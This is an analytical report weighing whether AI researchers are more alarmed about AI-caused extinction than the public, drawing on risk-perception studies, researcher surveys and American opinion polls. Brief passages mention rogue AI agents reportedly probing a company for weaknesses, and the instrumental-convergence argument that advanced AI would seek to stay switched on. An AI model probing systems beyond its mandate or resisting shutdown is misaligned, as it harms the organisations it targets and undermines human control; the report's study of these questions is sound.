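# Are AI Researchers More Alarmed About AI Catastrophe Than the General Public?

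## The usual gap between experts and the public, and the claim that AI reverses it

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how experts and the general public disagree about the dangers of technology, mostly by asking both groups to rate the same hazards. In most of their studies the experts rated the risks lower, a pattern we will call the usual gap. Nuclear power is the best-known example. Artificial intelligence (AI) seems to be an exception. Many AI researchers think there is a real chance that AI will kill everyone, while much of the public appears to see it as a useful tool with some drawbacks. The inversion claim is that AI reverses the usual gap, so that the researchers are more alarmed than the public.

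Surveys on AI risk cover outcomes of very different severity. Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans. Catastrophe means a very large harm short of that, with survey designers setting the threshold anywhere from 50 deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. Disempowerment means a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, and some surveys count it together with extinction.

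Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) is a recent version of the claim that AI reverses the usual gap. The column appeared in September, two days after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. It contrasted most people, who find AI only modestly useful, like a better search engine, with the many builders and obsessive users who fear that it could badly damage or destroy humanity. Anthropic's head of alignment science had just put the odds of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%. But the column was comparing how useful people find AI today with what others fear it might do later, and a person can find a chatbot underwhelming and still be frightened of its successors. Axios also reported in the column that the laboratories were worried about how much the public disliked AI.

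### The claim as an argument

Written out in full, the inversion claim needs five premises:

1. For most technologies, experts see less risk than the public does.
2. AI researchers put substantial odds on extinction or catastrophe from AI.
3. The public puts lower odds on those outcomes.
4. The figures for the two groups measure the same thing.
5. Higher odds amount to greater alarm.

If premise 1 is false, there is no pattern for AI to reverse, although researchers could still be more alarmed than everyone else. If premise 4 or 5 is false, the figures for the two groups could be correct and still not show who is more alarmed. Premise 3 is easy to assume without checking. In 2023, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that steers people towards careers in reducing extinction risks, published a post about a YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults. The post's title, *The public is more concerned about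 AI causing extinction than we thought*, suggests that the staff had assumed something like premise 3 until they saw the poll.

The evidence for premise 1 is older than the AI debate, and shakier than its reputation.

### How psychologists found the usual gap

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists at Decision Research in Eugene, Oregon, ran the most famous early study and reported it in *Rating the Risks* (1979). They gave people a list of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, surgery, spray cans and nuclear power. Each person ranked the items from least to most risky, then gave the least risky a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. "Risk" meant the risk of dying from the activity or technology, across American society as a whole.

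Three of the four groups were lay people: members of the League of Women Voters, college students, and members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people who do community work. The fourth consisted of 15 experts.

The three lay groups agreed about a good deal, rating motorcycles and handguns very risky and vaccinations and power mowers fairly safe. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first of the 30, while the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts also ranked police work and mountain climbing well below where the lay groups had them. But they ranked electric power, surgery and swimming higher, along with X-rays, which involve radiation as nuclear power does. So even in the founding study, the experts were not calmer about everything.

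To work out what people had meant by "risky", Slovic's team compared the scores with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the items. The experts' scores followed the estimates so closely that the team concluded the experts simply meant yearly fatalities. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) gives correlations from a 1985 account of the work. They were 0.92 for the experts, where 1 would be a perfect match, and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the three lay groups. Lay people were also considering something other than the number of deaths.

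Fear of disaster explained much of the discrepancy between nuclear power's risk scores and its death estimates, and Slovic and colleagues thought it might explain all of it. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the official American assessment of the time, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. Fear of disaster did little to explain the scores for most of the other items, which carry little risk of one.

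They also had all four groups rate each item on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk by choice, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and how much dread it provokes. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst end of all nine scales. The team could predict the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and lethality and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' scores. A statistical analysis then reduced the nine qualities to two underlying factors. Later researchers call them dread risk, which covers fear and catastrophic potential, and unknown risk, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to do harm. The review *High impact low probability events* (2026) still uses these two factors to explain why lay people and experts differ.

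Accounts of the 1979 results often omit that the experts rated the qualities of the 30 items much as the lay groups did. The experts agreed that nuclear power was dreaded, unfamiliar and hard to control, but they didn't count those qualities when they scored its risk. Some of the gap therefore arose because the two groups interpreted the word "risk" differently, and an AI survey can easily have the same problem.

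Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, described a "perception gap" between experts and the public over nuclear power and declined to say which side had the more accurate picture. Vivid news coverage can inflate lay fears, but experts can miss ways in which a system might fail, and they tend to be overconfident once they go beyond their data. In one of the paper's examples, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and each added a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer. None of the ranges contained it.

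### How solid the finding is

The sharpest criticism came two decades later, when Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. They argued that the early studies had weak methods and that the later ones didn't separate expertise from other traits. Expert samples tend to contain more men and more highly educated people than lay samples, and both sex and education are associated with how risky people find things. None of the nine studies had matched its groups on such traits.

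Wright and colleagues, two of whom had written the 2001 critique, later pointed out that the founding study had only 15 experts, and that nobody could be an expert on all of its topics, which included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. They also noted that the experts rated 26 of the 30 items as riskier than any of the lay groups did, the reverse of the usual gap. But I wouldn't read much into that result either, because each person scored the items relative to the one they considered least risky, and the experts spread their scores over a much wider range.

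The critics grant that most of the later studies found experts less concerned than lay people. They list studies in which toxicologists, nuclear scientists, aquatic scientists and computer scientists generally saw less risk than the public did. They also list two exceptions in which the groups' views were close, one on accidents in North Sea oil and gas production and the other on the political riskiness of foreign countries. They question what causes the difference and whether the experts' lower figures deserve more trust.

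In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe asked life-insurance underwriters and university students to estimate how often various events kill people. Both groups overestimated, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did better only at judging how many times deadlier one event was than another. Wright and colleagues blame a lack of feedback, because an underwriter may wait 20 years to learn that a judgement was poor. Estimates of the risk of human extinction have the same problem, since nobody has had any feedback on them.

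In *Aviation Risk Perception*, Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) addressed the complaint about mismatched groups by comparing 36 experienced helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,412 flying hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. Each rated 13 kinds of incident from 0 (no risk) to 100 (maximum risk). The pilots rated five of them significantly lower than the trainees did, including electrical failure (30 against 50) and lightning strikes (49 against 69), and rated none significantly higher. Their ratings also matched the incidents' true relative frequencies better. So a gap can persist when sex, schooling and nationality are the same, though the groups still differed in age by about 11 years, and trainee pilots don't represent the general public.

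The pilots were also at the controls, which may matter more than their knowledge. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that experts see about as much risk as the public does, except when they are responsible for managing the risk, in which case they judge it to be drastically smaller than the public does. He also thinks that novelty has little effect on lay judgements and that researchers have measured dread badly. If he is right about responsibility, the people who build AI should be calmer about it than the public, and alarm among them would depart further from the pattern than alarm among academics who only study it.

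### Nanotechnology, a partial reversal

AI would not be the first technology to worry its own scientists more than the public. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) surveyed 363 American nanotechnology scientists and engineers by mail and 1,015 American adults by telephone, using identically worded questions. They drew the scientists from a list of about 1,000 authors whose nanotechnology work had been cited at least five times.

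The survey covered seven possible harms. The public was more concerned about five of them, including lost privacy and lost jobs, while the scientists were more concerned about pollution and new health problems. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's press release on the study, *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public were concerned about pollution, and more than 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about health.

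Scheufele and colleagues trace the difference to what each group had heard. Specialists had been arguing for some time about how little research existed on the toxicity of nanomaterials, while the news media gave the subject little attention. Scheufele said at the time that the scientists were not reporting problems, only that nobody had done the research. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar idea from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. Uncertainty is not the same as alarm, but an unsure researcher may well put the chance of catastrophe at 5% where a confident outsider would put it at 0%.

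Nanotechnology is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, though. The risk most like an AI catastrophe was self-replicating robots, or "nanobots", and the public was more concerned about them than researchers were. In the US National Science Foundation's summary of the study, about one in ten members of the public considered nanobots a risk, against one in twenty researchers. Researchers were more concerned than the public only about fairly ordinary harms. Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues' *Risks and nanotechnology* (2007), a smaller Swiss comparison from the same year, surveyed 375 lay people and 46 experts and found the public more concerned.

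Premise 1 therefore holds as a tendency with known exceptions. Experts have rated most of the technologies in these studies as less risky than the public has, which may have as much to do with who the experts are and what they manage as with what they know. This tendency makes alarmed AI researchers unusual but not unprecedented, and it gives no reason to expect the public to be calm.

### What "alarmed" means, and how surveys count it

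Surveys use different questions to measure at least three kinds of alarm: likelihood (how probable people think an outcome is), worry (how much it troubles them), and priority (how high they rank acting on it). The same person can be high on one and low on another. For example, a nervous flyer may know that a crash is very unlikely, be afraid anyway, and still want the government to spend its money on road safety.

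AI researchers have mostly been asked how likely an AI catastrophe is. The best-known figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hide how much they differ, so they instead asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Pollsters also tend to ask the public about worry.

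Surveys also differ in whether they report the median or the mean. Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 84%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, with half of the other answers above it and half below. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 20%. One very worried person has raised the mean to four times the median, and surveys about extinction often include a few such people.

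A share is the percentage of respondents who pick a given answer. If 73 out of 100 people tell a pollster that they are somewhat or very concerned, the share is 73%, which doesn't mean they think the disaster has a 73% chance of happening. If the pollster asked the five people above the same question, perhaps all but the first would say they were at least somewhat concerned. The same beliefs would then produce a share of 80% and a median of 5%.

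## What AI researchers say about the chance of catastrophe

Premise 2, that AI researchers put substantial odds on extinction or catastrophe, rests mostly on the ESPAI surveys, usually the 2023 wave. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the surveys under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the 2023 results in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published under the same title in October 2025, also covers the 2022 wave.

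### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, including everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading machine-learning journal. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants about $50 each, and 2,778 people took part.

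Nearly all of them answered two questions that mentioned extinction. One was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which the team defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

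The other question came near the end and was more direct. Each respondent received one of three versions at random. All three began "What probability do you put on", followed by a cause and the outcome "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the basic version, the cause was "future AI advances". Another version kept that cause and added "within the next 100 years". In the loss-of-control version, the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

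Grace and colleagues report these answers for 2023:

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
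| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming that HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

On each question, at least half of the respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more. Their answers varied widely. On the HLMI question, one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or higher.

Researchers who got the loss-of-control version of the question gave higher figures than those who got the basic version, as also happened in 2022. This is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways together. Different people answered each version, so chance may explain some of the difference. Naming a mechanism may also make a disaster easier to picture. If a narrower question can double the median, most respondents probably don't have a precise figure in mind.

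Even so, 68% of respondents to the HLMI question thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

### How the answers changed between waves

AI Impacts also asked researchers the HLMI question in 2016 and 2022, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023. The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

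Between 2022, when 738 researchers took part, and 2023, estimates fell on the HLMI question but changed little on the direct questions. On the HLMI question, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. On the direct questions, the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% for the basic version and from 20.5% to 19.4% for the loss-of-control version, and both medians were unchanged.

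In 2022, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060. A year later, that date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but the median estimates of extinction risk hadn't changed. One might expect such a large shift to change researchers' estimates of the danger in one direction or the other, so this is another reason to treat the medians as loose impressions.

The 2023 figures, including the 5%, are three years old, and respondents gave them less than a year after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of the survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the group does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

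Grace and colleagues report that other teams' surveys from before 2023 gave similar or slightly lower figures. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two of the same conferences, whose median probability for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 2%. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 authors from computational linguistics conferences, and 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting exercise, gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100.

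### The objections to ESPAI

Some AI researchers thought the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm, and several explained why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In October 2025, Grace answered the main criticisms at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption. He is right about the HLMI question, but the three direct questions did not make that assumption, and their median answers were just as high and their mean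 answers higher.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, or what the AI would be able to do and when. This criticism is harder to answer. Grace concedes that nobody knows exactly which disasters the respondents had in mind. Her team added disempowerment to the question to cover anything that would amount to the end of humanity, even if some people were still alive. Some respondents wrote in comments about risks other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. The headlines that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated what the researchers had said.

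Other critics doubted that the right people had answered. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the email, leaving junior researchers and people keen to be heard. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers on extremely bad outcomes. The team had expanded from two venues to six in 2023 and found similar opinions in the new ones, but none of the six specialises in ethics, so Mitchell's point about the ethics conferences stands.

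Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and others questioned AI Impacts' funding. The group has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Grace replied that such work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents, to attract people who didn't care about the subject.

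Grace's best evidence against the suspicion that campaigners produced the headline figure comes from respondents who had given the subject little thought. The team asked everyone how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

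About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, a typical rate for a survey of this size, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Women responded less often than men and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who earned their first degree in Asia also responded less often than average, but they gave higher odds of disaster, so the two gaps in response bias the results in opposite directions.

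Dietterich's broadest complaint was that few respondents would have done a careful risk analysis before answering. Grace more or less agrees, and calls the forecasts rough estimates that need proper study. This is a serious weakness for judging how dangerous AI is, but it matters less for judging how alarmed researchers are, since they can be alarmed without having analyzed the risk carefully.

But the figure from people who had hardly thought about the subject may not be a sign of alarm. Suppose a researcher who can't remember ever considering superhuman machines types 5% in a web form when asked about the risk. Grace doubts that such a person means a minute probability, because someone who did would more naturally type 0% or 1%. That seems fair, but it is still hard to call the person alarmed in any ordinary sense, since they may not have thought about extinction until a few minutes earlier.

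### What researchers worry about when nobody prompts them

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They emailed 99,516 people picked at random from everyone who had posted an AI paper to a large preprint server since the start of 2020. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys from people working in 92 countries, about three-quarters of them in universities or research organisations.

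The UCL survey's response rate depends on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, while Grace gives 4%, which counts only the 4,260 included in the analysis. ESPAI's 15% response rate counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison.

The open question drew 3,718 written answers, which the UCL team sorted into 51 categories, with up to three for a single answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which covered answers about rogue AI or human extinction, came to 3.4%. More researchers worried that the public misunderstands AI (5.4%) or that people overhype it (5.1%).

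Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, warned in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% for existential risk leaves out a larger group of answers about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. That group made up 4.0% of answers. Another 1.0% were about humans losing their agency to automation, 1.6% were unspecified fears about safety, and 2.0% concerned superintelligent or sentient systems. Together with existential risk, these categories make up at most 12% of answers, and less if some answers fell into more than one category. Other categories may also include some fears of catastrophe. An answer about terrorists using AI to build a virus, for instance, would presumably have been counted under malicious use.

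About half of the researchers sampled thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI with broadly human abilities, was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable.

These results are compatible with ESPAI, in which about half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance, because a researcher can give catastrophe that chance and still worry more about something else. She might think there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity this century and a 95% chance that it will spread misinformation widely during the next election. Asked for the probability of extinction, she says 5%. Asked for the one thing that worries her most, she may well say misinformation, which is nearly certain, already under way and easy to picture. If every researcher answered this way, ESPAI's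 median would be 5% and nobody would appear in UCL's existential risk category.

Asking for "one thing" also reveals only a person's biggest worry. Someone who thinks extinction is a silly idea could give the same answer as someone who is badly frightened of it but even more frightened of dictators with AI. Asking for a probability has the reverse problem, because it raises an outcome the person might never have mentioned and requires a number for it.

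ESPAI's own data show a similar pattern. In 2023 the team showed eleven AI scenarios to 1,345 respondents from the same pool that produced the 5% median, and asked how much concern each scenario deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, one in which a powerful AI system has the wrong goals and causes a catastrophe came seventh.

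The UCL survey therefore doesn't refute premise 2, which is about odds, but it does make it harder to infer alarm from those odds. Only 9% of the researchers said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the samples differ in geography as well as expertise, since the researchers were surveyed globally and the public only in Britain. Still, the usual gap between researchers and the public appears to hold on this general question. When choosing from a list, both groups picked the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

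*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

### Safety specialists and everyone else

ESPAI and the UCL survey both cover AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates how worried experts differ from unworried ones. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one of the conferences that ESPAI uses, and got 111 responses. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the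 study.

Of these 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, because an expert can think that researchers should take a risk seriously and that people exaggerate it. A journalist who quoted only one of the shares could make the group appear either frightened or relaxed, depending on which one they chose.

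Safety researchers agreed much less than other respondents with two reassuring statements about AI. Field scored agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. On the statement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71. The high industry average on the first statement fits Sjöberg's argument that people who manage a risk tend to see less of it, but this could be due to chance, since the survey included only about 18 people from industry and 10 from safety research.

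Field's own explanation is that many of the experts did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the argument that advanced AI systems would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals. Many were also unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that have become more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

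Field infers that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments, but the correlations are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

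Field directly tested whether reading changes opinions by giving each participant one of four short passages. One was by Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher who takes the risk seriously, and another was an ordinary magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. People can learn only a little from a short excerpt, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments.

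Leaders in AI safety give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5%, which was the median for AI researchers in 2023, to 95%.

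The question wasn't limited to AI, so some of the 25% reflects nuclear war and other dangers. At least one respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and considered disempowerment a separate and significant possibility that might not even make the future bad. The selection of respondents matters more than either point, because the organisers invited people for their work on preventing catastrophe, and people seldom build a career around preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely. One person who discussed the results online objected that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle within the safety world.

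Premise 2 is therefore true of published AI researchers, in a modest form. As of 2023, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at about 5%, without having thought about it very much. That is a substantial risk by the standards of any other industry. Journalists often get their more dramatic figures from safety specialists, such as Anthropic's head of alignment science, who featured in the Axios column. An argument that combines safety specialists' probability estimates with ESPAI's number of respondents will make the profession seem more frightened than it is.

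### A panel with a lower bar for catastrophe

The inversion claim is about catastrophe as well as extinction. The largest recent study of expert opinion on AI catastrophes is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which consulted a panel of 272 experts in late 2025. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others have written, and may then revise their answers.

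The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. For each one, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, the highest being "catastrophic", for the five years to late 2030. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking. With practical, affordable safeguards in place, the average was still above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment with rising inequality.

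These probabilities look far higher than ESPAI's and cover a much shorter period, but the threshold for catastrophe is also far lower. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, far short of extinction, and an outcome could reach this top level without any deaths.

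Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm may not be equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that some experts may have focused on money because it is easy to count. They also describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

The results would be odd if taken literally. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the combined chance the answers imply is lower, and nobody asked the panel to estimate it. Still, if the experts had a million deaths in mind for each risk, they were predicting a terrible five years. It seems more likely that many of them were thinking of large financial losses or damage to institutions.

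The panel also differed from ESPAI's sample of machine-learning authors. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, the panel included academics, risk and governance staff from banks and other large companies, government policymakers and people from national AI safety institutes. The difference between the panel's 21.5% and ESPAI's 5% is therefore not a sign of growing alarm, because the figures come from different groups and ESPAI's is for the end of humanity, while the panel's is for an outcome that could be a $100 billion loss.

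## What the public says in opinion polls

Premise 3 is that the public puts lower odds on extinction or catastrophe from AI than researchers do. American pollsters have asked about AI and the end of humanity many times since 2023, but they seldom ask for odds. Most ask how concerned people are, and a few ask them to choose a word such as "likely" or "moderate". The results show the share of people who gave each answer, so the polls can't settle premise 3 on their own. They can test the assumption behind it, that ordinary people are fairly relaxed about AI while those who build it worry.

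### The polls behind the headlines

The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Quinnipiac asked American adults how concerned they were that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. A further 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

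Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents (programs that act on their own) doing so. More people chose humans (52%) than agents (33%), so some of the 73% may have been thinking of a dictator or terrorist using AI. AI researchers have similar fears, since malicious use was the most common worry in the UCL survey.

Two weeks earlier, the news outlet Politico had published a poll about the size of the risk. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Together these make 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22%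 saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), and the remaining 15% or so presumably didn't know.

Landymore's headline overstates the poll's findings. Public First measured how big people think the risk is, and someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified. Still, the 17% is hard to reconcile with premise 3. On ESPAI's HLMI question, only one researcher in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or higher, and "almost certain" should mean much more than 25%. Some respondents may have meant only that AI almost certainly *could* destroy humanity, not that it will.

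A third poll, Yahoo/YouGov (2025), surveyed 1,770 American adults almost a year earlier, from 23 to 27 October 2025. Of those, 53% said it was likely that AI would destroy humanity.

### What was in the news

The September 2026 polls followed unusually alarming news. The Anthropic researcher whose resignation prompted the Axios column had just left. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed his proposal, while President Trump dismissed the warnings about human extinction. On the day Politico released its poll, The Express Tribune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed the AI company Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before a major hack. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported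 that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

These polls may have caught public fear at a peak caused by the news, but two findings give reason to doubt that the news explains most of the alarm. Eleven months earlier, the Yahoo/YouGov poll had already found that a majority expected AI to destroy humanity. And Quinnipiac found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from its March poll. That question wasn't about extinction, so fear of extinction could still have jumped, but the result doesn't suggest a general panic.

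The Politico poll also asked Americans what they made of the warnings from AI leaders. About half thought the leaders genuinely believed that AI could kill humanity, and 26% thought they were saying so to make their products seem more powerful. Some of those who think the warnings are sincere may be worried because of them. This complicates the inversion claim, which treats researchers and the public as if they formed their opinions separately. If researchers' warnings frighten the public, public alarm will tend to rise as researchers become more alarmed.

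### YouGov's repeated question

The polling company YouGov has asked nearly the same question since April 2023, so its figures are the best guide to how opinion has changed. The question begins "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility" and ends "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". People can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure.

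YouGov first put the question to 20,810 American adults, of whom 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Some readers suspected that earlier questions had primed the respondents, who had just answered one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about pausing AI development. The second question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April 2023. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the question about a pause to after the one about extinction, and asked about AI alongside eight other threats to humanity. It also let people call extinction by AI impossible, which 10% did, and asked only the others how concerned they were. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again totalling 46%, so the questions that came before the extinction question in the first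 poll evidently made little difference. This second poll was the one that surprised the staff of 80,000 Hours.

The overall share has since fallen and recovered:

| Date of poll | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | 19% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | 18% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | – |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | – |
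| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 16% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 18% |

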